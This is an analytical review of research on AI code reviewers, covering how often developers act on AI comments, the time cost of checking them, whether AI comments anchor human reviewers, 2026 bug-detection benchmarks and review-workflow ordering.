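Useless AI comments waste reviewers' time, but a comment that leads to a better change may be worth the time it takes to read. Estimates of the share of AI comments that people act on range from 7% to 73%, largely because researchers count different things.

Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, showed LLM-drafted comments to reviewers at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft, who chose which to publish. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* checked whether suggested code reached the merged version. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, classified developers' replies to the AI reviewer CodeRabbit. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted discussions someone had marked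 as resolved on GitHub.

| Source | AI reviewer | What counts as acting on a comment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olewicki and colleagues | RevMate, built on GPT-4o | The reviewer publishes it | 8.1% at Mozilla, 7.2% at Ubisoft |
| *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* | Several agents | The merged code resembles the suggestion | 16.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | CodeRabbit | The developer's reply accepts it | 36.4% |
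| Cynthia and colleagues | Codex, Cursor, Copilot | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | 54.8%, 67.2%, 72.9% |

The highest figures are the least informative about whether the code improved. A developer can mark a discussion as resolved after fixing the problem, after deciding that there isn't one, or just to clear the page. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity of zero or less. One revision rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero, the next fixes the fault completely, and a later one brings it back. The discussion can stay marked as resolved throughout. Alenezi tested only artificial code histories, so how often this happens in real projects is unknown. The 73.8% of comments that developers at Beko labelled as resolved may likewise include some that did not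 lead to a lasting fix.

AI comments can be useful even when they are left unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the AI's point without closing the discussion.

Lin and colleagues began with 332,693 CodeRabbit comments from 239 projects but could classify only the 31,073 that received a reply. Developers accepted 36.4% of these, rejected 56.3%, and brought in a colleague to discuss the other 7.3%. The acceptance rate across all the comments could be anywhere from about 3%, if developers ignored every comment they didn't answer, to 94%, if they silently fixed all the unanswered ones. The rejection rate among the replies is probably a little high, because under the labelling rules any reply was a rejection unless it showed agreement or brought in another person, so even a question to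 CodeRabbit counted as one.

Figures from industry are close to the 36.4%, though they were measured differently. Developers at Atlassian changed the code after 38.7% of Rovo Dev's comments, and *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites an estimate of nearly 40% for Google's AutoCommenter.

### AI suggestions compared with human ones

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* offers the fairest comparison between AI and human reviewers because it applies the same strict test to both. A suggestion counts as adopted if a later commit changes the same line, the new code is closer to the suggestion than to the original, nobody reverts the change, and the pull request merges. By this test, developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5% of 25,673 human ones.

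Pull request authors adopted about 14,600 suggestions from AI reviewers and 14,500 from human reviewers. For each suggestion they adopted, they had to deal with five unadopted ones from AI reviewers, but fewer than one from human reviewers. Human reviewers may also have been more selective about when to propose exact code. They did so in 21% of the conversations they started, compared with 57% for AI reviewers.

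Some unadopted suggestions were still useful. In a sample of 383, the AI was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in 24% it had found a real problem that the developer fixed in a different way. If that held for all unadopted suggestions, people would have acted on

16.6% + 0.24 × 83.4% ≈ 37%

of them in one way or another. The sample came from suggestions that somebody had answered, which most had not, so the true figure could be quite different.

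On average, adopted AI suggestions added about twice as many statements to the code as adopted human suggestions did. They also added more branching, so later reviewers have more to read.

### What checking a comment costs

False alarms explain much of the wasted effort. In the CodeRabbit data, 43% of the rejected comments reported a problem that didn't exist. These false alarms made up about a quarter of all the comments developers answered. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a page would keep loading more results forever. The developer replied that the server decides whether there is another page, so the loop would end. The reply was only three short sentences, but writing it required knowing how the server behaved. In other cases, CodeRabbit had misread the lines it was reviewing, which a developer can usually see without looking elsewhere.

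Of these researchers, only Olewicki and colleagues timed how long reviewers took to check AI comments. Their trial covered 587 reviews by 59 people over about six weeks in 2024. At Ubisoft, reviewers had to click on a draft comment to read it, so the researchers could measure the time from opening a comment to deciding on it. The median was 27.6 seconds for comments that reviewers published and 16 seconds for the rest. The median total per review was 43 seconds, but the slowest few percent took more than five minutes. These times are upper bounds, because the clock kept running if the reviewer turned to something else.

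With about 7 comments in every 100 published, the cost of each published comment, including the time spent on the others, was roughly

(93 × 16 + 7 × 28) ÷ 7 ≈ 240 seconds,

or four minutes. Reviewers also marked some unpublished comments as useful tips for themselves or for the author. Counting those, 28% of the comments had some value, and the cost per helpful comment falls to about a minute. Because the calculation treats medians as averages, it leaves out the extra time that a few difficult comments took.

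Four minutes of a reviewer's time is easier to justify for a serious bug than for a better variable name. Reviewers at both organisations published about 18% of the suggestions for tidying code but only about 5% of the claims that something was broken, so much of what they got for their time was minor. Of the 37 reviewers who answered a survey afterwards, 24 said the tool had slowed them down, though several still thought it worthwhile. One said that reviews were slower but better, because the comments made reviewers think more about the code.

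These timings come from an old model, and it isn't obvious whether newer ones would raise or lower them. Reviewers can dismiss a vague or trivial remark in seconds, but they need longer to confirm a specific claim about how two files interact, even though it is more likely to be right. If the Ubisoft times applied to Copilot, checking its average of 5.1 comments per review would take 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. The comments have been getting more useful. The share of answered CodeRabbit comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025.

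The length of AI comments adds to the work. In the open-source conversations, AI comments on human-written code averaged 29.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) per line of code discussed, compared with 4.1 for human comments. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers were less likely to resolve long and complex comments, and most likely to resolve those that included code they could apply directly.

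Teams can filter out useless comments, but they lose some useful ones too. Lin and colleagues trained small language models to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject. The best model caught 87% of the rejected comments, and developers had rejected 68% of the comments it flagged. Applied to 100 comments of which 56 deserve rejection, such a filter would remove about 72. Roughly 21 of the remaining 28 would be useful, compared with 44 of the original 100. But the filter would also remove about half of the useful comments, possibly including some that pointed to real bugs.

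Some teams have scaled back AI review after complaints. Among the developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed, 11% had done this or seen a team do it, and 39% said that AI reviewers post too many comments at least half the time. One interviewee had let a review bot post by itself until colleagues objected that it was far too wordy. The interviewee now runs it privately and sorts through its findings before posting any. Colleagues see fewer bad comments as a result, but the interviewee has to do the filtering.

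### Effort per change and total effort

An AI reviewer can make each review quicker and still leave people with more reviewing to do. If it reduces the time per pull request by a share *s*, and the number of pull requests grows by a share *g*, total time falls only if

(1 + g) × (1 − s) < 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a maintainer reviews 40 pull requests a month at 15 minutes each, for a total of 600 minutes. An AI reviewer saves three minutes on each by catching routine faults, but its comments take one minute to check, so a review now takes 13 minutes. If the number of pull requests rises by 10%, to 44, the total falls to 572 minutes. If it rises by 25%, to 50, the total rises to 650 minutes, even though the AI saves just as much time on each pull request.

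With the 10% increase Xu and colleagues estimate, an AI reviewer would have to save just over 9% of the time per pull request to break even. They didn't measure how long maintainers spent reading, and merge rates are no substitute for that measurement. Their conclusion that Copilot increases the burden therefore assumes a saving below this break-even point, which nobody has shown.

AI that writes code has increased reviewers' work much more than AI review has. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, so reviewers would have had to halve their time on each one to keep up. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 61% of respondents described low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers as a problem, and 26% called them a major problem. An AI reviewer that saves a few minutes per change can't offset that much growth. This is consistent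 with Newman and colleagues' finding that developers who use AI for review don't find it easier to keep up.

AI review may make some pull requests harder to handle. Xu and colleagues describe one in which the author and Copilot went back and forth until the change covered several unrelated matters. The maintainer then asked the author to split it up, complaining that it seemed "to attempt to do everything at once". Copilot's suggestions may each have been reasonable, but together they gave the maintainer a larger change to handle and the author the extra work of splitting it.

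If the author works through Copilot's comments before a colleague looks, the colleague's review gets shorter, but the author has more to do and the team may not save any time overall. In many projects, the same people write and review pull requests. Cynthia and colleagues found that, of the Copilot comments resolved by the pull request's author, 78% were resolved by core developers, the most active fifth in each project. That is partly because core developers write more pull requests, but their reviewing time is also the scarcest.

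Total effort can't grow indefinitely, because reviewers have limited hours. A volunteer who gives a project five hours a week will probably still give it five hours when the number of pull requests rises by a quarter. Either the extra pull requests wait longer, or every pull request gets a fifth less attention. The time spent per pull request can therefore fall even if the AI reviewer saves no work.

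## Whether human reviewers miss more defects

In what appears to be the only controlled experiment on the question, developers who started from an AI's review missed about as many planted defects as developers who had no AI review. But they seem to have searched in fewer places, so the AI may have replaced some of their search instead of adding to it. The experiment used a 2023 model. The best AI reviewers of 2026 catch many more bugs, so a lapse in human checking now lets fewer bugs through per change.

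### An experiment with planted defects

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) counted missed defects directly by injecting 48 defects into 12 small programs and having 29 developers review the programs. All but one of the developers were working professionally at the time, and they averaged 11 years of programming experience. The programs covered six tasks, such as a stopwatch, a to-do list and a maze generator, each written in Java and Python. Each program had 75 to 528 lines and one to seven defects.

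About 14 of the 48 defects made a program do the wrong thing. In one, a function that should convert numbers to base 16 used base 8. The others made the code slower or harder to maintain, for instance through duplicated code or documentation that didn't match what the program did. This is close to the usual mix in real reviews, where about a quarter of the problems people raise affect how a program behaves.

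The researchers asked each developer to review three programs, one under each of these conditions:

- no AI review;
- a review by GPT-4, which the researchers had asked for a detailed review of the program;
- a complete review that listed every injected defect and nothing else. The researchers wrote it, had ChatGPT reword it, and told participants that it was automated.

Developers who received a review could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. Because not everyone finished, the researchers selected 72 of the 96 completed reviews, 24 per condition, so that all three conditions covered the same programs equally often.

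| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Injected defects in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
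| Total time (median) | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |

Reviewers kept 89% of what GPT-4 wrote, according to the paper. That figure is presumably an average of each review's percentage, since 7.1 out of 8.8 is 81%. GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the injected defects on average. The final reviews that developers built from these identified a median of 50%, the same median as the reviews that developers wrote from scratch.

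The final reviews that started from GPT-4's comments listed about four more issues than unaided reviews, but the extra issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The injected defects averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other issues averaged 1.6. The raters agreed only loosely on individual issues, though they seldom rated the same issue at opposite ends of the scale.

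### Whether the reviewers searched less

GPT-4's review identified 42% of the defects, and the people working from it found about 50% in total. They seem to have accepted its list and hardly searched for anything else. Tufano and colleagues interpret the result similarly, as a bias towards the places the AI had pointed to. Whether the numbers support this interpretation depends on what the same people would have found without the AI.

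One way to estimate how much reviewers found by themselves is to subtract the AI issues they kept from their final total:

11.8 − 7.1 = 4.7

Unaided reviewers reported 7.7 issues, while reviewers with GPT-4's help seem to have found 4.7 of their own, about 40% fewer. But this count understates their work, because a reviewer who notices a missing check that the AI has already reported has nothing to add. If they would have found three of the 7.1 AI issues anyway, their total would also be 7.7. The count also leaves out the effort of judging 8.8 AI issues and deleting the bad ones.

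Three issues out of 7.7 would be an overlap of 39%, well above the 10% that Crupi and colleagues found when they compared GPT-4 Turbo with human reviewers in open-source projects. The paper doesn't report the overlap in this experiment, but it was probably higher than 10% because one short program contained everything a reviewer needed to know.

The share of injected defects is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose a person finds half of the defects whether or not the AI has found them too. An AI that finds 42% and a person who searches just as hard as before would then find

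1 − (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.71,

or about 71% between them. At the other extreme, the AI finds only defects that the person would have found anyway, and the combined total stays at 50%.

The observed 50% is at the very bottom of this range. Reviewers who were anchored to the AI's comments would produce it, but so would careful reviewers if GPT-4 had found only the easy defects. The total therefore can't prove anchoring by itself. (The calculation is also rough, since 42% is a mean and 50% is a median.)

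The places where reviewers commented are better evidence. Individual reviews covered about as many lines with GPT-4's help as without it, but the 24 unaided reviews together covered 484 distinct lines, compared with 371 for the 24 that started from GPT-4's comments. In one Java program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that neither of the other two had mentioned, while three reviewers with GPT-4's comments raised three such issues.

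Some of this agreement is automatic, because everyone who reviewed the same program with GPT-4's help started from the same comments and kept most of them. But that alone can't explain the lower total, because if these reviewers had also commented everywhere they would have without help, GPT-4's comments could only have added lines to the total.

Anchoring may not explain all of the difference. Without an AI review, several people might attach the same complaint to slightly different lines, but if the AI has already made the complaint, they might all keep its choice of line. The paper also reports no statistical test of the combined totals, and one comment on a long function can add dozens of lines to a total. The line counts make it likely that people searched fewer parts of the program, but they don't show how many fewer.

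The complete review provides a check that avoids the problem of overlap. It listed only the injected defects, so every other issue in the final review came from the reviewer. That leaves

9.6 − 4.0 = 5.6

issues of the reviewer's own. Unaided reviewers reported 7.7 issues, of which about two were injected defects (half of the average four), leaving 5.7. People who received a list of all the injected defects therefore went on to find about as many other issues as people who started with nothing. This is hard to square with the idea that they stopped looking once they had a list, although their comments too were spread over fewer lines than the unaided reviewers' comments.

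GPT-4's help also didn't save reviewers time. Reviews took 56 minutes on average with it and 42 without it, though the difference isn't statistically significant and a few slow reviews account for much of it. With the complete review, people spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes of writing when they worked alone. Their confidence in the result didn't differ significantly between the three conditions, averaging between 3.5 and 3.8 out of 5 in each.

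The AI's comments probably redirected effort without clearly reducing it. People spent time checking the comments and still found faults, but in fewer places. The group with GPT-4's help missed no more injected defects than the unaided group. If anchoring did any harm, it made the two searches together find less than the 71% they might have found separately.

### How precise the result is

The experiment had 24 reviews in each condition, so it could easily have missed a substantial effect. The researchers estimated how GPT-4's review changed the odds of finding an injected defect, adjusting for the program, the type of defect and the reviewer's experience. The estimated odds ratio is almost exactly 1, but its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 2. Within that range, someone who would find 50% of the defects alone could find between 33% and 66% with the AI review.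 The true uncertainty is probably greater, because most developers contributed more than one review.

The task was also unlike most pull requests. Participants reviewed whole programs, most short enough to read in one sitting. Someone reviewing a change across 30 files has more reason to rely on AI comments to decide where to look. In daily work, people also learn over months how far to trust a particular tool. Two or three reviews are too few for them to become complacent or sceptical.

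GPT-4 was a weak reviewer by current standards, and it worked without access to tests or a surrounding project. One of its reviews reported no issues. A human reviewer who has seen a tool miss obvious faults may keep searching carefully, so the result may not hold for a tool that rarely misses them.

### One human comment compared with a full AI review

Spadini and colleagues showed developers a colleague's comment about one bug, and the comment made no detectable difference to whether they found three of the four remaining bugs. This seems to be evidence against anchoring, though the counts make it weaker evidence than that summary implies. Each code change contained a second bug of the type in the comment and one bug of a different type.

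| Bug to find | Saw the comment | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| First change, same type as the comment (unchecked empty value) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change, different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change, same type as the comment (unusual input) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change, different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

In both code changes, people who had seen the comment found the bug of the different type somewhat less often, but neither difference is statistically significant. When the results are pooled, 63% of those who saw the comment found the bug, compared with 71% of those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 29 percentage points lower to 11 higher. The researchers argue that any harm would be negligible even in a larger sample, but a fall from 82% to 67%, if real, would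 matter to a team.

The comment still helped on balance. People who had seen it found 1.16 of the two remaining bugs on average, compared with 0.95 for those who hadn't. The gain came mainly from more people finding the unchecked empty value. An AI reviewer could help in the same way by pointing out one instance of a fault that also occurs elsewhere in the change.

A full AI review gives a stronger impression that someone has already checked the code than a single comment does. It also takes longer to work through, which delays the reviewer's own search for defects.

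The order in which people read code can affect what they find, even without comments. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment in which 106 students and practitioners reviewed the same files in different orders and were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. AI comments that lead a reviewer to read certain files first could have a similar effect.

### Newer experiments

Experiments since 2024 have tested related questions. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people decided whether to accept or reject nine small pull requests after seeing GPT-4o's recommendation. They agreed with the AI 67% of the time when they saw only the recommendation, 89% when they also saw a list of reasons, and 77% when the tool also highlighted the relevant code and explained each reason in detail. Only the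 difference between 67% and 89% is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

A plausible list of comments can therefore make people more willing to go along with an AI. It is unknown whether it also leads them to accept a mistake, because the AI's recommendation matched the project's real decision every time, so agreeing was right in every case. No group worked without the AI, and an error in the random assignment made some pull requests appear more often under one condition than another. The detailed explanations may have helped people think critically, since every participant who wrote that they disagreed with the AI's reasoning, or were unsure of it, had seen them.

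A workplace trial suggests that people do check AI output when they feel responsible for it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024, in which an AI drafted code to fix problems that human reviewers had raised. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw these drafts, because they felt they had to check them before approving the change. The slowdown disappeared when the team hid the drafts from reviewers by default. The trial measured review time rather than defects, and people may check code that is about to enter the product more carefully than a comment.

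Automation also redirected reviewers' attention before language models did. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) finds that reviewers in six open-source projects shifted their attention from test code to the product's code after adopting GitHub's system for running automatic checks. Researchers who found the same shift today could easily attribute it to an AI reviewer added later, even if the automatic checks had caused it.

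*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) uses injected faults and eye tracking, which could be a much more direct measure of where reviewers look than their comments are. But it tests the effect of telling people that a language model wrote the code, not of showing them AI comments. Combining its method with the conditions that Tufano and colleagues used would test anchoring better than either experiment alone.

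### What AI reviewers catch in 2026

AI reviewers have improved a lot since GPT-4 found 42% of the injected defects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested them on 1,000 real bugs from 98 public projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change merged. People found the other half later, and the researchers traced each one to the pull request that introduced it.

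Each AI agent received the project as it stood at the time, without its later history, and didn't know that the change contained a bug. It could explore and run the code. The researchers counted a bug as caught if it was among the agent's top five findings.

| Model | Bugs that people caught in review | Bugs that people found only after merging | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
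| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

The share of bugs caught rose by half in the five months between Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). The gain was larger for bugs that human reviewers had missed. A review by the best agent cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

These percentages cover only known bugs, and the test doesn't penalise false alarms. The best agent reported about six findings per pull request. Some of the findings that didn't match the known bug may have been real problems, while others wasted the reader's time. The researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged three invalid as test cases.

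Results from public projects probably overstate how well the agents detect defects. On 800 further tasks from two very large repositories at one company, detection fell by up to 25.5%. One reason is that reviewers could recognise 46% of the public bugs from the changed lines alone, but only 23% of the company's. This difference explains only a fifth of the gap. The models' training data may also have included some of the public code, and perhaps the fixes, but it can't have included the company's.

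The agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that require knowledge of other parts of the project. In a pull request to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because the author's description and a code comment both stated what it was supposed to do. In another case, Claude Opus 5 treated the faulty line as the correct example and checked other parts of the file against it. A human reviewer who relied on that review would have had a reason not to check that line.

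*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a similar failure in a much smaller test of five short functions, each with one planted bug. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the bug relied on specialist knowledge. One function used the wrong method to estimate values between known interest rates. In all five reviews of it, the AI questioned whether the input was sorted and declared the function correct. Someone who followed up that comment would have checked the sorting rather than the method.

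More often, though, the best agent's comments would at least have pointed a reviewer to the file with the bug. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 correctly identified the bug in 75% of runs and commented on the file that contained it in 91.9%. In about two thirds of the runs where it missed the bug, it had therefore commented on something else in the same file. When the agent misses a bug, reviewers who use its comments to decide which files to open would often still open the right one, but those who look only at the lines with comments would usually miss the bug too.

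### What a lapse in checking costs

If an AI reviewer finds a share *a* of the defects, a fall of ten percentage points in the share of the rest that the human finds lets through an extra

(1 − a) × 10

percentage points of all defects. With GPT-4's 42%, that is 5.8 points. With Claude Opus 5's 71.9% on public projects, it is 2.8 points. A lapse of the same size costs less than half as much because the AI leaves fewer defects for the human to catch.

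The public bugs also show how much human review still adds to a strong agent. By the benchmark's design, people had caught half of the bugs. The agent and the original reviewers both missed

0.5 × (1 − 0.642) = 0.179,

or 17.9% of the total, while the agent alone missed 28.1%. If people gave up reviewing and relied on the agent, the number of missed bugs would rise by more than half, but it would still be well below the 50% that people missed without it. In the 2024 experiment the balance was different, because GPT-4 alone missed 58% of the defects, more than unaided reviewers did.

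People had caught only 36% of the bugs that Claude Opus 5 missed, compared with half of all the bugs. This confirms that the bugs a strong AI misses are also harder for people to find. Human reviewers who see an AI's comments will therefore tend to find a smaller share of the remaining bugs even if they check as carefully as before, so a low catch rate for those bugs isn't by itself a sign that they are checking less.

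The value of human review depends on the kinds of defects people catch as well as the number. Compared with the agents, people were better at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs and those that make software unreliable. If reviewers put in less effort, the code may therefore first become harder to change, which no one notices for months. But the human may be the only reviewer able to recognise severe faults that depend on company-specific rules or specialist knowledge.

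Relying on the AI alone is harder to justify for company code. If the full drop applied to the best agent and meant 25.5 percentage points, the agent would catch about 46% of known bugs. There is no measured human rate for the same bugs, but at that level a lapse in human checking would do nearly as much harm as it did with GPT-4.

Growth in the number of pull requests can cancel out the improvement. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. If each change contains as many bugs as before, and the detection rates for public projects apply, 310 bugs now arrive for every 100 that used to. People alone missed 50 of the original 100. A strong agent and careful people together would miss 17.9% of the 310, or about 55, and the agent alone would miss about 87. More bugs would therefore reach the product, even though each change would get a better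 review than before.

These calculations assume that people review just as carefully however good the AI is, but the document-checking experiment that Cymek describes suggests that they may become less careful as the AI improves. No one has repeated the code review experiment with an AI reviewer as strong as those of 2026, so how much such a tool reduces human checking is still unknown.

### Defects found after merging

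Comparing defects found after merging in similar changes with and without AI review could show whether more or fewer get through in real projects, but no study appears to have done this. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still called for controlled and field studies of whether reviewers trust automation too much. Xu and colleagues use merging as a proxy for quality, which can't reveal defects that everyone overlooked. The rising approval rates in *Habituation at the Gate* are a warning sign, but they don't measure defects either.

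The closest field data come from He and colleagues. While AI review spread at their company and human review became less common, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. The researchers see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but acknowledge that both measures are coarse.

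The same study also found that, with the amount of AI use typical of April 2026, developers opened an estimated 1.8 times as many pull requests as before but 2.6 times as many bug fixes, so the proportion of bug fixes grew by about 44%. Developers may have finally had time to repair old faults, or they may have been repairing new faults that reviewers had missed. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no records of when each bug first appeared. They also identified bug fixes partly from titles, and AI tools label their changes more consistently than people do, so some of the increase may come from better labelling.

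Even a clear rise in bugs wouldn't show that AI *review* was responsible, since by the end of the study AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) finds that 4.5% of merged changes by AI agents needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for changes by people. A team that adopted AI coding and AI review together could therefore see more defects after merging even if its reviewers had become better at finding them. The paper also finds that size, review activity and other information available at merge time barely distinguish the changes that later needed a fix from those that didn't.

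A company that randomly chose which pull requests received AI comments could separate the two effects. If 3% of changes normally need a fix within a month, the company would need roughly 14,000 pull requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3.6%. That is a lot for most open-source projects, but a company like the one He and colleagues studied could collect that many.

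## Whether the order of review and the approval rules change the effect

A team can show an AI's comments to the reviewer before the review begins, hide them until the reviewer has finished, offer AI help only on request, or give the comments to the author before submission. The choice probably affects how much independent checking people do, but no study appears to have compared any two of these arrangements on time spent or defects found. The controlled experiment by Tufano and colleagues compared showing the comments first with having no AI review. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared showing them first with offering help on request at the Swedish company WirelessCar, but it covers only what developers thought of each.

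Approval rules affect effort more directly, because they determine whether a second person has to review the change at all. Since September 2026, teams on GitHub have been able to count Copilot's approval as one of those a change needs.

| When the AI's comments appear | Reviewer's attention | Time | Who verifies the comments | Evidence on human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the human review | May settle on the places the AI marked | No saving in the controlled experiment | Reviewer and author | One controlled experiment, with a 2023 model |
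| After the human review | Unaided search first | A full review, plus checking the comments | Reviewer, then author | None; only recommended |
| On request | Follows the reviewer's own questions | Depends on how much the reviewer asks | Whoever asks | Preferences of ten developers |
| Before submission, to the author only | No AI comments to follow | More for the author, probably less for the reviewer | Author | Developers call it helpful; nobody has measured it |

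### Hiding the comments until the reviewer has finished

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review last, as a second check. By then the reviewer has finished searching, so the AI's comments can't narrow the search. The reviewer keeps all the issues they found on their own, and any correct comment from the AI is a gain.

The gain depends on whether people and the AI find different defects. The overlap in the controlled experiment is unknown, so the gain could have been anywhere from zero to about 21 percentage points.

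The order matters less with a stronger AI. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, people had reviewed the code without seeing the agents' comments, so the combined human and AI results roughly show what share of the bugs a team could catch by showing the comments last. If seeing Claude Opus 5's comments first made people stop searching altogether, the team would miss only about ten percentage points more of the bugs. With GPT-4, it could miss up to 29 points more.

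Showing the AI's comments last saves the reviewer no time. The reviewer has to do a full review, including writing up routine faults that the AI would have caught, and then check the AI's comments. At the speeds Olewicki and colleagues measured at Ubisoft, checking an average Copilot review would add about two minutes. The pull request's author also waits longer for any feedback.

Hiding the AI comments at first may lose less time than it seems, because showing them first didn't save time in the controlled experiment. But most of the developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed say AI has made their reviews faster. If they are right, a team that hides the comments gives up that time saving.

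Hiding the AI's comments prevents anchoring but not complacency. A reviewer who knows that an AI will check the change afterwards may search less carefully from the start. Nobody has tested how large this effect is in code review.

By default, Copilot reviews a pull request on GitHub only when someone asks, so teams can already have a person submit a review before requesting one from Copilot. According to GitHub, Copilot's review usually arrives in less than 30 seconds. The automatic settings don't support this order, because they start Copilot when the pull request opens, after each new push, or while the change is still a draft. When Copilot reviews a change again, it may repeat comments that someone has already dismissed.

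A product's default settings can determine the order of review for a team. In July 2026, turning on GitHub Code Quality, a tool that checks code for reliability and maintainability, also made Copilot review every pull request to the main branch. GitHub reversed this in early August, after users said they should choose whether to add a reviewer (GitHub, 2026).

Comparing agent-first and human-first discussions on GitHub can't show which order is better, because nobody assigned the order or hid the AI's comments from anyone.

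### What developers at WirelessCar preferred

Aðalsteinsson and colleagues had ten developers, four of them from the team that owned the code, review two real pull requests of similar, moderate size. For one pull request, an assistant built on OpenAI's o4-mini model began with a summary and a list of possible problems. For the other, it only answered the developer's questions. The assistant could search the change, the rest of the code and the ticket that explained why the team wanted the change. The researchers varied which pull request came with which kind of help, watched the sessions, and interviewed the developers afterwards.

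The developers generally preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large changes, unfamiliar code and low-risk work. Some preferred help on request when they knew the code well or wanted full control, and one was evenly split between the two. The paper doesn't give a count for each preference. Both pull requests were of moderate size, so the preference for large changes is a prediction.

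Much of the preference for the AI-led review may have been for its summary, not its list of problems. Developers who liked it praised its overview of the change. In the on-request sessions, the researchers encouraged developers to ask specific questions and not to request a summary. A team could show the summary first and the suspected faults last. One participant proposed nearly this order, in which the AI explains what the code does, the reviewer looks for problems unaided, and the reviewer then asks the AI whether there are any more. A summary can still mislead a reviewer about what a change does, but it doesn't single out a few lines as needing attention.

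The same participant worried that concentrating on the AI's suggestions would make them miss other problems ("I might get a bit colored"). The researchers had designed the on-request version partly to avoid this, citing the controlled experiment. But with that version, reviewers can ask only about things that seem worth asking about, so someone who doesn't suspect that two processes might interfere with each other won't ask the AI to check. Another participant wasn't sure how to phrase questions to get useful answers.

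Developers wanted the AI to lead when they didn't know the code, which is also when they would have the most trouble noticing its mistakes. This preference can still be reasonable, because reviewers who don't know the code would find fewer problems on their own and so have less to lose from anchoring. Careful reviewers who know the code have more to lose, and some of the developers wanted less help in that situation. One participant thought AI-led review would help most in teams whose reviewers usually skim a change and approve it.

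On-request help also affects who is responsible for the AI's comments. When a bot posts automatically, it may be unclear whether the author or the reviewer should verify what it wrote. A reviewer who asks the AI a question in private will usually check the answer before passing it on, so the author sees fewer false alarms. But because the exchange is private, colleagues can't see how much the reviewer relied on the AI.

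### Giving the AI's review to the author

One WirelessCar participant thought the AI-led review might be more useful to the author before submission than to the reviewer. Newman and colleagues recommend that teams require authors to work through rounds of AI review before asking a colleague for a review.

People who favor having the author handle AI comments before human review argue mainly that the author should know what the code is meant to do and can often judge a comment faster than a colleague can. Working through the comments may also help authors understand code that an AI wrote for them. The reviewer then receives a cleaner change and, if only the author sees the comments, isn't influenced by them.

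Of 14 measures for easing review that don't depend on AI review tools, the one respondents rated highest was expecting authors to review their own work. Among those who answered, 41% had used it or seen it used, and 27% put it among the two most helpful measures. But the question covered checking by hand as well as with AI, so the results don't show how much AI contributes. In a separate question about AI review, 69% had used or seen a step in which AI reviews the code before a person does. Newman and colleagues note that respondents' reports that a measure helps don't demonstrate that it works. They add that author-run AI review may not by itself free reviewers for design questions, because authors and reviewers see a change differently.

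The arrangement also depends on authors taking the step seriously. In the survey, 49% of respondents said authors are unable to explain a change more often than before AI-assisted authoring, and 26% said less often. An author who doesn't understand the code can pass the AI reviewer's comments straight to the AI that wrote it, so the human reviewer is still the first person to think about the result. One engineering manager asks everyone to run the team's review agent before submitting, then asks the AI the same question on the pull request to see whether they did. This takes the manager some time, but probably less than finding the faults by hand.

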